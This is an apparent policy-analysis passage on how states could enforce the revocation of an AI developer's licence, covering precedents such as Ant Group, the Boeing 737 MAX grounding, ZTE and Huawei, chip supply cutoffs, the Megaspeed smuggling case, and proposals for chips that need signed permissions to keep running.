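In 2020 China halted a share sale by Ant Group, one of its most valuable companies, two days before trading was due to begin. Ant, which runs the payment service Alipay, was about to sell shares worth roughly $34 billion in Shanghai and Hong Kong, which would have been the largest such sale in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, criticised financial regulators in a speech. On 2 November regulators summoned Ma and published draft rules requiring online lenders to put up at least 30% of the money for loans they made jointly with banks. Ant had been supplying about 2% of the money for the consumer loans it arranged. On 3 November the Shanghai exchange suspended the sale, which regulators had approved in October.

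As in the Anthropic case, officials had both a serious reason to act and a grudge, but this penalty lasted much longer. Regulators made Ant restructure itself as a financial holding company. Ma gave up control in January 2023, and that July regulators fined the company 7.1 billion yuan, nearly $1 billion. But they never closed it, and hundreds of millions of people kept paying with Alipay. The authorities brought a national champion under control while keeping its services running, and they would probably try to do the same with an AI developer that broke international rules.

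Chinese action against AI companies since then has been milder. In 2025 the internet regulator announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in a campaign against unlawful uses of AI. In January 2026 the commerce ministry began examining whether Meta's purchase of Manus, an AI agent company that its Chinese founders had moved to Singapore, complied with rules on technology exports. Like Lutnick's letter, the Manus review aimed to keep a technology out of foreign hands. No order to a leading Chinese developer to stop training or withdraw its main model has become public.

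### The Boeing 737 MAX

The grounding of Boeing's 737 MAX is the better precedent for foreign pressure. The aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, together killing 346 people. China grounded it on 11 March, and the European Union and many other governments followed the next day. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the aircraft and let Boeing employees do much of the certification work, said on 12 March that it had found no basis for grounding it. The FAA grounded it on 13 March, hours after Canada did, citing new satellite data and evidence from the crash site.

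Boeing is one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers and among the biggest American exporters, so the case shows that a government will stop an important product of a company it depends on. It also shows that the home regulator may be the last to move. Foreign regulators did not need American consent to ground the 737 MAX, because each controls its own airspace. By 13 March the plane could hardly fly anywhere outside North America, so the FAA gave up little by grounding it too.

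An AI developer would be harder to pressure by closing foreign markets. Much of an airliner's value comes from flying between countries, whereas a company can train and use an AI model entirely within its own country. Even Boeing kept building the grounded 737 MAX until January 2020, ten months after every major market had closed to it. The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the flight-control software that contributed to both crashes. Regulators had grounded one model until Boeing fixed it, without revoking the company's right to build aircraft.

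### Bills that would let Washington block models

In late 2026 several members of Congress proposed to replace improvised orders like Lutnick's with a clear legal power. None of the bills is law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones:

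- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.
- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three.

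A separate bipartisan bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

These powers mostly cover releasing or operating a model. A developer barred from selling a model might still use it internally, such as to help build the next one, so a regime meant to stop development would need something closer to the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth.

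Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an agency that could review an emergency in 72 hours and impose a temporary order, followed by independent validation and a written decision within 30 days. Remedies would start with a patch and monitoring and get stricter as the danger increased. Courts could review the orders. An order would lapse automatically if the agency missed its deadline, whereas a revocation is supposed to last. This process would be slower than Lutnick's letter but much more likely to survive a lawsuit.

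### If the request came from a rival

Clear legal authority at home to shut down a developer would make it easier for a government to act on a foreign complaint. Its own evaluators could check the evidence, and it could present a shutdown as its own decision, as the FAA did when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX and cited new data instead of China's earlier grounding. A quiet request with good technical evidence might therefore work better than a public vote, because any shutdown after a vote would look like giving in to foreign pressure.

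But a government with the legal power to stop a company may not want to use it at another country's request. Suppose an order resting on doubtful law has a 60% chance of surviving in court, and the government would grant a rival's request one time in ten. The chance of a lasting shutdown is then 0.6 × 0.1 = 6%. A well-drafted statute that raised the order's chance of surviving to 95% would raise the total only to 9.5%, while doubling the chance that the government grants the request under the old law would raise it to 12%.

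A government would probably be reluctant to shut down its own leading AI company. Rasser warns that every unpredictable pause in access to American models pushes customers towards Chinese ones, which are cheaper and nearly as capable. If the United States shut down a developer at China's request, China would gain those customers. A government could also use its domestic regulatory power as an excuse to refuse, replying that its own regulator had examined the model and found it safe. And a government that can already decide who uses its developers' models has more to lose by closing one of those developers, because it would give up a tool it controls.

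Domestic control may make foreign inspection harder. The administration finished its framework for vetting frontier models in August but kept it secret. In October, Conner could not establish whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). If it does, an inspector from another member state could not lawfully test the model in dispute.

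As Hashim and colleagues describe them, the bills would let the government act because a model is dangerous. A developer could exceed an international training limit with a model that no American regulator considered dangerous, so Congress would have to make an international finding of a violation a ground for suspension. Without such a law, American courts would probably not enforce the finding, just as they refused in 2008 to enforce the International Court of Justice's order on the Mexican prisoners. Members of Congress might accept such a clause before they knew which company it would affect, but they could repeal it once they knew.

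## Would stopping the supply of chips enforce a revocation?

If a home state will not close its developer, other governments can still refuse to supply chips. Frontier training needs large numbers of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Belfield compares this with nuclear trade, where each sensitive good that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has six to 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

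### Who controls each link

A company such as Nvidia designs the chip but does not make it. A factory uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon with light. A packaging plant then joins the chip to high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory that supply it with data. Data centre operators use the finished chips themselves or rent them out.

| Link | Main companies | States in control | When a refusal would hurt |
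|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft, Google; Alibaba, Tencent | United States; China | At once |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Huawei, Cambricon | United States; China | Within months |
| Printing and packaging | TSMC | Taiwan | Within months |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung; Micron | South Korea; United States | Once stocks run out |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML | Netherlands, with American influence | After years |

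TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates packaging, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative to its packaging at a comparable scale. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, so the Dutch government could stop new sales by itself. Cutting off memory would require both South Korea and the United States to stop supplying it. A ban on lithography machines would be the slowest measure to take effect, because factories could keep using the machines they have.

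Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims authority over goods that foreign factories make with American technology or tools. The Commerce Department added two such rules in December 2024, along with controls on high-bandwidth memory, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

Most companies in the chip supply chain never deal directly with an AI developer. TSMC sells chips to Nvidia, which sells them to server makers and cloud companies. To cut off one developer, Taiwan would have to make TSMC demand that Nvidia and all of Nvidia's customers refuse to supply that developer. Nvidia is subject to American law, so it could comply only if the US government allowed it.

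### When the home state controls a link

France and Britain control none of the main links in the chip supply chain, so the enforcing states could cut off a French or British developer if they agreed to. A Chinese developer depends much less on those states, because China has its own chip designers, factories and cloud companies, though its best chips are weaker. The United States and its partners already withhold the most advanced chips and chipmaking machines from China, so threatening a cutoff would add little pressure.

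China can retaliate by withholding rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced broad controls on them, weeks after the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Under a truce between Trump and Xi, the Commerce Department's export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), suspended the ownership rule for a year, and China suspended its new controls.

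An American developer would be the hardest to cut off. Taiwan and South Korea make most of what goes into its chips, so in principle they could stop its supply. But Taiwan relies on American weapons for its defence, and TSMC earns more than two-thirds of its revenue from customers in North America. ASML's most advanced machines contain light sources from a factory in California. If Taiwan refused to supply an American company, the US government could block the tools and software that TSMC needs for everything else it makes. TSMC also has a factory in Arizona that already makes advanced chips.

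### A million chips and no more

A developer cut off from new supply keeps the chips it already has, unless the home state seizes them or their makers have built in a way to disable them.

Suppose a developer and its main rival each have a million chips when the cutoff begins. The rival doubles its stock every year, and the developer buys none. Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train models, so assume each chip achieves three times as much every year as it did the year before.

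| | At the cutoff | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's chips | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Rival's chips | 1 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| What the developer can do, in chips at the cutoff | 1 million | 3 million | 9 million |
| What the rival can do, in chips at the cutoff | 1 million | 6 million | 36 million |

After two years the developer has a quarter of its rival's computing power and would lose customers and staff as a result, but it can train a model nine times as demanding as it could before the cutoff. If a model becomes dangerous at a level that took five million chips at the start, the rival could reach that level in about 11 months and the sanctioned developer in about 18, so the cutoff delays it by about seven months.

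Chips also break down, and a sanctioned developer could not easily replace them. If a tenth failed each year, the developer would take about two more months to reach the dangerous level. But once foreign customers left, the developer could train on the chips that had served them. The home state could also give it chips owned by other domestic companies.

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues restricts research on better algorithms as well as the size of training runs, because better algorithms let a developer do more with the same compute. Foreign governments could not enforce the research limits in the developer's home state without its cooperation. At best, they could stop their own researchers from publishing ideas that the developer would use.

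A rival that kept its license would have to obey the limit on training runs, however many chips it owned. If the limit were 10^26 operations, a million H100 chips running at half speed would reach it in a little over two days. A sanctioned developer that ignored the limit could run the same number of chips for ten weeks and complete a run thirty times as large. Having more chips would still help the rival serve customers and run many experiments, but the sanctioned developer could train the larger model.

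### ZTE

The most abrupt cutoff on record was that of ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company whose main shareholder is partly owned by state-owned companies. In 2017 ZTE admitted that it had illegally shipped American technology to Iran, agreed to penalties of up to $1.19 billion, and promised to discipline the staff responsible. The US Commerce Department later found that ZTE had paid most of them their bonuses and lied about it. In April 2018 the department barred American companies from supplying ZTE for seven years.

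ZTE depended on American firms for phone processors, optical parts and the licensed version of Google's Android software. On 9 May, less than four weeks after the order, the company announced that its main business had stopped.

Four days later Trump wrote that he was working with Xi to get the company back into business quickly, because too many people in China were losing their jobs. The US and China were in trade talks at the time. In June ZTE agreed to pay $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and accept compliance officers chosen by the US government for ten years. The Senate passed a bill that would have restored the ban, but congressional negotiators removed the clause. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 13 July, less than three months after imposing it.

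The threat made ZTE accept terms it would not otherwise have accepted, including a large deposit that it would forfeit if it offended again. But the ban lasted only until the American president wanted something else from China, and ending it required only one government to change its mind. A licensing regime could in principle be steadier if several governments had to agree before any of them resumed sales, though a supplier state could still leave the regime and resume sales on its own.

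ZTE was also unusually exposed to a supply cutoff. It built chips into the phones and network equipment it sold, so it ran out of products when deliveries stopped. An AI developer keeps the chips it buys, and it could go on using them after a cutoff.

### Huawei

In May 2019, after charging Huawei, a much larger Chinese telecoms company, with breaking sanctions on Iran, the United States put it on a trade blacklist that required suppliers to get a license before selling it American technology. The damage was limited at first because the Commerce Department granted temporary exemptions, and Huawei had a large stockpile of parts and could still have TSMC make the chips it designed.

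In 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its rules to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment. TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders in May and stopped deliveries in September. Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, that November. Huawei's revenue fell 29%, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021.

Huawei survived because it had other businesses, enough money to pay for years of research, and support from the Chinese state. In August 2023 it released a phone with an advanced processor made by SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, whose technology American officials had hoped to hold further back. By 2024 Huawei's revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, and it had become China's main designer of AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend.

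Gaps in the controls contributed to Huawei's recovery. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese design company, after a processor matching one it had made for Sophgo was found inside a Huawei Ascend chip. SMIC also still had older ASML machines that the Dutch government had allowed it to buy. Huawei's case therefore shows what a rich, state-backed company can do under a leaky embargo, and a tighter one might have held it back for longer.

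The timing matters most for a licensing regime. Huawei had sixteen months to prepare between its blacklisting and the last TSMC delivery. A frontier developer that saw a revocation coming would also buy as many chips as it could before the vote.

### American controls in late 2026

Washington eased its chip export controls on China at the start of 2026 and tightened them at the end of the year. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse certain chip exports to China with case-by-case review. This made possible sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one generation behind the company's best. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

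The Chinese government then restricted the imports itself, to reduce the country's dependence on American technology. In November, around 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for the government's permission to enter the mainland, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these licensed products to China in the quarter ending in October, then stopped shipping them without explanation.

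Chinese companies had also been renting American chips in other countries, which the controls on exports did not clearly forbid. A rule that took effect on 19 November addresses this in several ways, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out:

- Exporters need a license if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. The threshold works out at about 760 H100 chips, and linked data centres count together.
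- Data centres that already provide this much must obtain a license within 90 days to carry on.
- Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil need a license, with an exception for American companies.

Rented chips are the part of a developer's compute that enforcing states can take away quickly. If the 90-day rule works, it will be the best evidence so far that a compute cutoff can reduce the compute a company already uses as well as what it buys later.

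### Smuggling and Megaspeed

On 3 December Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

Much of the questioning was about Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented out Nvidia chips. McGuire, in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, recounts how it grew:

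1. In October 2023 Washington blocked sales of AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they operated.
2. Three weeks later Megaspeed's ownership moved to a new company in Singapore, and after four more days it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash.
3. Alibaba committed to using its services, lenders provided billions of dollars, and Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. The sellers needed no license because it was a Singapore company on paper.
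4. In June 2025 Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal list of companies it would not sell to, but other Nvidia customers went on supplying it.

Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban, according to a Bloomberg investigation reported by Stanciuc (2026). McGuire thinks some of the chips may have come from Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a blacklisted Chinese server maker. American rules did not prohibit sales to Chinese-owned companies inside the United States.

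The total is still unknown, and Huang did not give it. Internal documents from 2024 and 2025 record $13.3 billion of Megaspeed contracts, including a $1.52 billion order from Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary. But InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026), which relays a Reuters report, says the documents do not prove who used the chips or that any physically reached China. The US government blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex in late November. Alibaba denies that Apex broke the rules.

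Grunewald (2026) estimates in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Yang (2026) reports in *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* that even universities on the American blacklist have obtained Nvidia chips.

If Grunewald is roughly right, the controls have not stopped Chinese companies from getting a great many chips, but they have made those chips slower to obtain and easier to take away. A cutoff of one company would probably leak more than the present controls on a whole country. If others in the developer's home state could still import chips legally, a friendly firm or ministry could buy them for the developer without any smuggling. The enforcing states would therefore have to ration chips to the entire home state, which would make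 enforcement more burdensome for everyone.

### Chips that nobody can locate

Koopmanschap and Barten divide chip control into three tasks: stopping monitored sites from breaking the rules, ensuring every new chip goes to a monitored site, and finding chips that are already hidden. For each task, they look for the "enforcement breaking point", the scale below which a measure stops working.

They expect inspectors to manage monitored sites, because cutting the power remains possible as a last resort. They also expect governments to be able to control new supply, since there are so few chip factories that governments could halt production altogether, and nobody could build a secret one today. Finding hidden chips is the part of enforcement that would fail first.

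Using counts from the research group Epoch AI, Koopmanschap and Barten give a total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips in the world:

- Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them.
- It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners.
- The other 3.36 million or so belong to smaller companies and owners it could not identify.

Investigators can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI located data centres that house only 15% of the total, about three million chips. It looked only for the largest sites, so a determined search would find many more. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the remaining chips, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which is a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

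Small sites are hard to distinguish from ordinary buildings. A data centre with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a modest building. With 1,000, it uses the same type of cooler as a hotel or supermarket. With 100, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The 10-megawatt limit on reliable satellite detection comes from one automated search of images, which found every site in its sample above that size and missed all four below it. Electricity records help little in finding the smallest sites, because 10,000 to 30,000 data centres and millions of other commercial buildings draw more than 0.1 megawatts.

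These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in under eight months, and 100,000 would do it in just over three weeks. Intelligence agencies may detect more than a single search of satellite images did.

Their confidence about new supply looks too high given the Megaspeed case. They assess only what is technically possible, and the failures in that case were legal and commercial. Nvidia's customers sold the chips openly to a company whose papers were in order, and no chips were secretly taken from a TSMC factory. A registry that tracked each chip to its final building would have caught this only if someone had the authority and the will to ask who was renting the chips.

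Hidden chips matter most when the home state claims to have closed the developer. Inspectors would then have to check that the company had given up all its chips, and they could not be sure of this with a million chips unaccounted for worldwide. Hidden chips matter less when the home state openly protects the developer, because the developer then has no need to hide.

### Do repeated cutoffs wear the tool out?

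Nvidia's Huang and other critics of export controls have long argued that cutting off a country teaches it to do without its suppliers. Evidence from China partly supports this. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Huawei's Eric Xu said in the autumn that Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) attributes Nvidia's retreat there to geopolitics and the push for self-reliance. The state-run Global Times reported in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma, 2026) that Huawei had brought its next processor forward by three quarters, to early 2027, and planned a new one each year until 2029.

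China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the cutoffs. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014 and made semiconductors a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan in 2015, three years before the ZTE ban. The bans probably sped up the effort by giving Chinese customers a reason to buy from domestic suppliers they had previously avoided.

Controls on machines and memory have the opposite effect, because they limit how many chips those suppliers can make. Huawei's products still trail Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), and the money that flowed through Megaspeed suggests that Chinese companies cannot get all the chips they need at home. McGuire expects Congress to extend these controls by the end of the year by passing the MATCH Act, which would ban exports to China of ASML's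 immersion machines, the most advanced that China can still buy.

For the illustrative developer, the effect of a cutoff depends heavily on domestic supply. Without a cutoff, it would have bought three million chips over two years, bringing its stock to four million, the same as its rival's. If domestic factories could supply a tenth of those purchases, it would end with 1.3 million, about a third of its rival's stock. If they could supply six-tenths, it would end with 2.8 million, or 70%, and the cutoff would be little more than an inconvenience.

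The claim is probably right about China but wrong about most other countries. China has a vast home market, its own chip designers and a state that will pay for years of losses. France or Canada could resent a cutoff just as much but be unable to replace TSMC. Restrictions on finished chips also appear to lose their effect sooner than restrictions on the machines that make them, but the machine restrictions take years to work, which is too slow to punish a training run.

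Selling chips to a country would keep it dependent and make the threat to stop more frightening, but a later cutoff could not take back the chips already sold. The H200s in Hong Kong are already on Chinese territory, and Beijing could let them into the mainland on the day a cutoff began. They are more than half as many as the 1.12 million chips that Epoch AI attributed to China.

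## Could AI chips be built to stop working when a license is withdrawn?

A compute cutoff leaves the developer with every chip it already owns. Several researchers have proposed AI chips that run only while someone outside the company keeps authorising them. After a revocation, the members of the regime would stop authorising the developer's chips, which would halt within days or weeks.

### A permission that runs out

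Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a minimal version that chip makers could deliver as an update to firmware, the basic software that controls a chip. It relies on a small file that permits one chip to do a set amount of work. Designers call the file a license too, but it is separate from the developer's license to train models, so "permission" is clearer. The scheme works as follows:

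1. The developer sends the issuer the identity numbers of its chips.
2. The issuer checks that the developer still complies with its license, then signs a permission for each chip with a secret key.
3. The chip checks that the signature is genuine, that the permission is meant for this chip, and that nobody has used it before.
4. The chip runs normally and counts down its allowance as it works.
5. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip halts until it receives a new permission.

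If the developer loses its license, the issuer stops signing permissions for its chips to run. Petrie's sample permission covers 10^15 clock cycles, roughly a week of continuous running. A courier could carry the permission files to a data centre that has no internet connection. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or an international body use such permissions as a "pause button" for AI development. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers letting a chip continue at reduced capacity instead of stopping completely.

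A chip with a remote off switch runs until it receives a command to stop. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send that command to chips that are offline, shielded or in an unknown place. A chip that needs renewal, by contrast, stops if it receives nothing.

Cutting the power at a monitored site is faster and needs no special chips. But someone has to cut it, and in the home state that would be one of the state's own officials. It would also stop every other customer's work in the building. An issuer can refuse permissions to a single developer, or to chips that a government claims to have lost.

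### Thirty days

Suppose the issuer renews every chip's permission daily, and each renewal replaces the old permission and lasts 30 days. A developer that loses its license can then run its chips for at most 30 more days. If the permission limits the amount of work instead of setting an expiry date, as Petrie's does, each chip can do up to 30 days' worth of work, and an idle chip keeps its allowance.

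That is far shorter than the years a developer could keep using its chips after a ban on new sales, but it is still long enough for a lot of training. The table assumes a developer with a million H100s running at half speed and a license that limited training runs to 10^26 operations.

| Length of permission | Training possible after revocation | Longest failure of the issuer that honest developers can sit out |
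|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.4 times the limit | 1 day |
| 7 days | 3 times | 7 days |
| 30 days | 13 times | 30 days |
| 90 days | 39 times | 90 days |

The reserve that keeps a revoked developer going also protects honest developers when something goes wrong. With one-day permissions, a two-day fault in the issuer's computers would stop every licensed developer, and hospitals and companies would lose access to their models. With 30-day permissions, hardly anyone would notice the fault. A developer that inspectors had wrongly accused would also have a month to clear its name before its chips stopped. Petrie's 2025 paper suggests that permissions should last for days, so that issuers have time to restore a broken connection.

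Other mistakes would do damage however long each license lasted. If the issuer lost every copy of its secret keys, the chips would stop working permanently, and a flaw in the circuits that check licenses could disable chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

A month would probably be enough for a defiant developer to finish the training run that led to the revocation, so the mechanism is better at preventing the next model than at stopping the one in dispute. The regime could give the developer less time by halting renewals as soon as it turned inspectors away, and resuming them if it let the inspectors in.

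### Who signs

The manufacturer already has the technical means to reach its customers' chips, but Petrie's 2024 paper argues that it should probably not decide who gets permissions, because refusing a customer would hurt its reputation. It could instead distribute permissions that someone else had approved. A manufacturer also has to obey its own government. If Nvidia signed the permissions, the US government could make it stop a French developer's chips and keep an American developer's running, whatever the regime had decided.

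If the US government signed them itself, the result would be the same, only more obvious. European lawmakers have already complained of an American "kill switch" over the June 2026 order against Anthropic, though that order did not affect any chips in Europe.

An international body would be more neutral, but deadlock there would be much more dangerous than at the United Nations. Monitoring of the Iran sanctions stopped when UN members could not agree on experts, whereas a similar dispute over who should sign chip permissions would stop the world's AI chips. The body would need a rule that kept existing developers running during a dispute over its own staff or budget.

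Several governments could instead hold a key each. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes shared control of chips as similar to distributing a veto, in Belfield's words "akin to" one. Who gets the veto depends on how many signatures a chip needs. Suppose the United States, China and the European Union hold the keys:

| Signatures a chip needs | To keep its own developer running, a key holder needs | To stop a rival's innocent developer, a key holder needs |
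|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | Nobody else | Both others, including the rival's own government |
| Any two of three | One other key holder | One other key holder |
| All three | Both others | Nobody else |

If a chip needs only one government's signature to keep working, no single government can shut down a company that has broken no rule. But the home state can always sign for its own developer, so the others could never revoke an American or Chinese license. Requiring all three signatures makes revocation easy, but it lets any one government shut down companies that have followed the rules. Petrie's 2024 paper mentions requiring signatures from two-thirds of the approved regulators as one possibility. With three key holders, an American developer could then keep operating if the EU signed along with the US, while a Chinese developer would need a signature from Washington or Brussels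 in addition to Beijing's.

The two-thirds rule looks best for revocation, but great powers are unlikely to accept it. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Onni Aarne and James Petrie expect any major state to insist on enough votes to block a decision against it. Without them, other states could combine to restrict its chips or force it to share its technology.

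### Keys to a rival's data centres

Aarne and Petrie also consider giving each bloc of countries the ability to disable much of the other blocs' AI computing. Each chip would need permission from every bloc, as in the last row of the table. Aarne and Petrie do not expect governments to use this power regularly. It would be meant to let a country that was falling behind press the leader to slow down or share its technology.

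The arrangement would appeal to the lagging country, which might otherwise be tempted to attack if it feared its rival would soon have a decisive military advantage. The leader might accept because a rival that could stop the leader's data centres by withholding a signature would have less reason to bomb them. The leader could also stop the rival's chips, which would protect it if the rival ever took the lead.

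Finke treats this as the favourable scenario in the literature on AI agreements and assumes it will not happen. Without such keys, Finke expects a great power to keep its word mainly to protect its reputation.

The strongest reason to refuse such chips is the risk of blackmail. A government could withhold its signature over tariffs, Taiwan or anything else, without seizing or attacking anything. China has already used its rare earths as leverage in this way. To limit this risk, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority of key holders extend existing permissions when negotiations fail. But with only two blocs, a majority would require both, so either could still block an extension.

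Each government would also worry that the other had secretly freed its own chips. Aarne and Petrie model the choice between keeping an agreement and breaking it to restart the race. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at zero. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when

V × (1 − R) × W < 1

where V is the value of winning the race, R is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and W is the chance that whoever breaks the agreement first goes on to win. If V is 1.5 and R is 10%, a government should keep the agreement unless breaking it first would give it at least a 74% chance of winning. If V is 2, the figure falls to about 56%.

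Locked chips could push W above either figure. A government that had removed the locks from its own chips could refuse to sign licenses for anyone else's, shutting down its rivals' data centres while its own kept running. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think agreements that only check compliance would probably be more stable than ones that restrict the chips. Locking chips is therefore a better penalty against a company than against a government that may have prepared for it.

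### Chips that armies use

Intelligence agencies and armed forces run AI on the same types of chip as companies do, and often use the same companies' models. If their chips needed a rival's signature to keep working, the rival could disable them at the start of a war. Aarne and Petrie observe that if a country's military came to consist largely of AI systems, whoever controlled them would in effect control the country. Armed forces would therefore not accept chips that need foreign permission to run.

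Governments would therefore insist on exempting military chips, and the exemption would have to be large enough to be useful. If the home state of the developer with a million H100s exempted a tenth of them, those 100,000 chips, running at half speed, could complete about 16 runs at the 10^26 limit in a year. After a revocation, the government could hire the company's engineers, put them to work on the exempt chips and call the project a defence programme.

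Inspectors could in principle check what exempt chips were doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, but still conclude that states could verify rules on data-centre computing after about five years of serious effort. Those rules could cover frontier training runs, which take place in data centres, though AI-enabled weapons would remain largely unverifiable. The remaining difficulty is political, because a government would have to let a rival's equipment monitor its most secret computers.

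### What exists in December 2026

Some of the necessary technology already exists. Public documents suggest that the H100 can reject firmware its maker has not approved and block a return to an older version, according to Petrie's 2024 paper. Petrie estimated that within a year a permission system could be added to chips already in use, and that building a sturdier version into new chips would take two to four years. However, expiring permissions controlled by an outside regulator still exist mostly as designs.

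Location checks are further along. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply to work out the farthest away the chip could be. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that engineers have demonstrated the technique on H100s. Nvidia has said it will require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). These checks locate a chip but do not stop it. Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed in June 2025 because the company had resisted inspections, according to *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026). The cutoff did not disable the chips Megaspeed already had.

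The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would make the Commerce Department require a security mechanism on exported chips within a year of enactment. Under a July 2025 draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), location signals, regular audits or certificates from an American operator would all qualify. According to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a July 2026 news report on Senator Jim Banks's website, the Senate was expected to add the bill to its annual defence bill. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, wrote that the final text was due in December.

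The U.S. Chip Security Act would do little for a licensing regime. It covers chips that go to foreign countries, so an American developer's chips at home would be exempt. It also doesn't require that chips can be disabled. *The Chip Security Act*, an explainer by supporters, quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring "a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The supporters present this as an advantage because Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

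Companies' claims about feasibility deserve some suspicion. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)).

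China objects even to the possibility of such controls. In July 2025, after American lawmakers proposed location tracking for chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor. The Chinese government is therefore unlikely to buy chips that need an American signature every month.

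### How secure the lock would have to be

The proposals are strongest against thieves and smugglers, and weaker against a state-backed developer that could draw on a government's laboratories. Petrie's 2025 design would scatter thousands of small checking circuits across each chip, so that defeating any one of them would not unlock it. Ten thousand of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area. The design is mainly meant to stop a secret private project with a billion dollars from unlocking chips in large numbers. Petrie describes the case of a government openly trying to unlock chips in its possession as "ambitious".

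Other researchers are similarly cautious. Until research has advanced substantially, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect determined states to get round checks built into chips. They also list untrusted chip suppliers among the unsolved problems. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing chips are secure enough against well-resourced states. They argue that inspectors in data centres can often make up for missing technology, but inspectors need the home state's consent.

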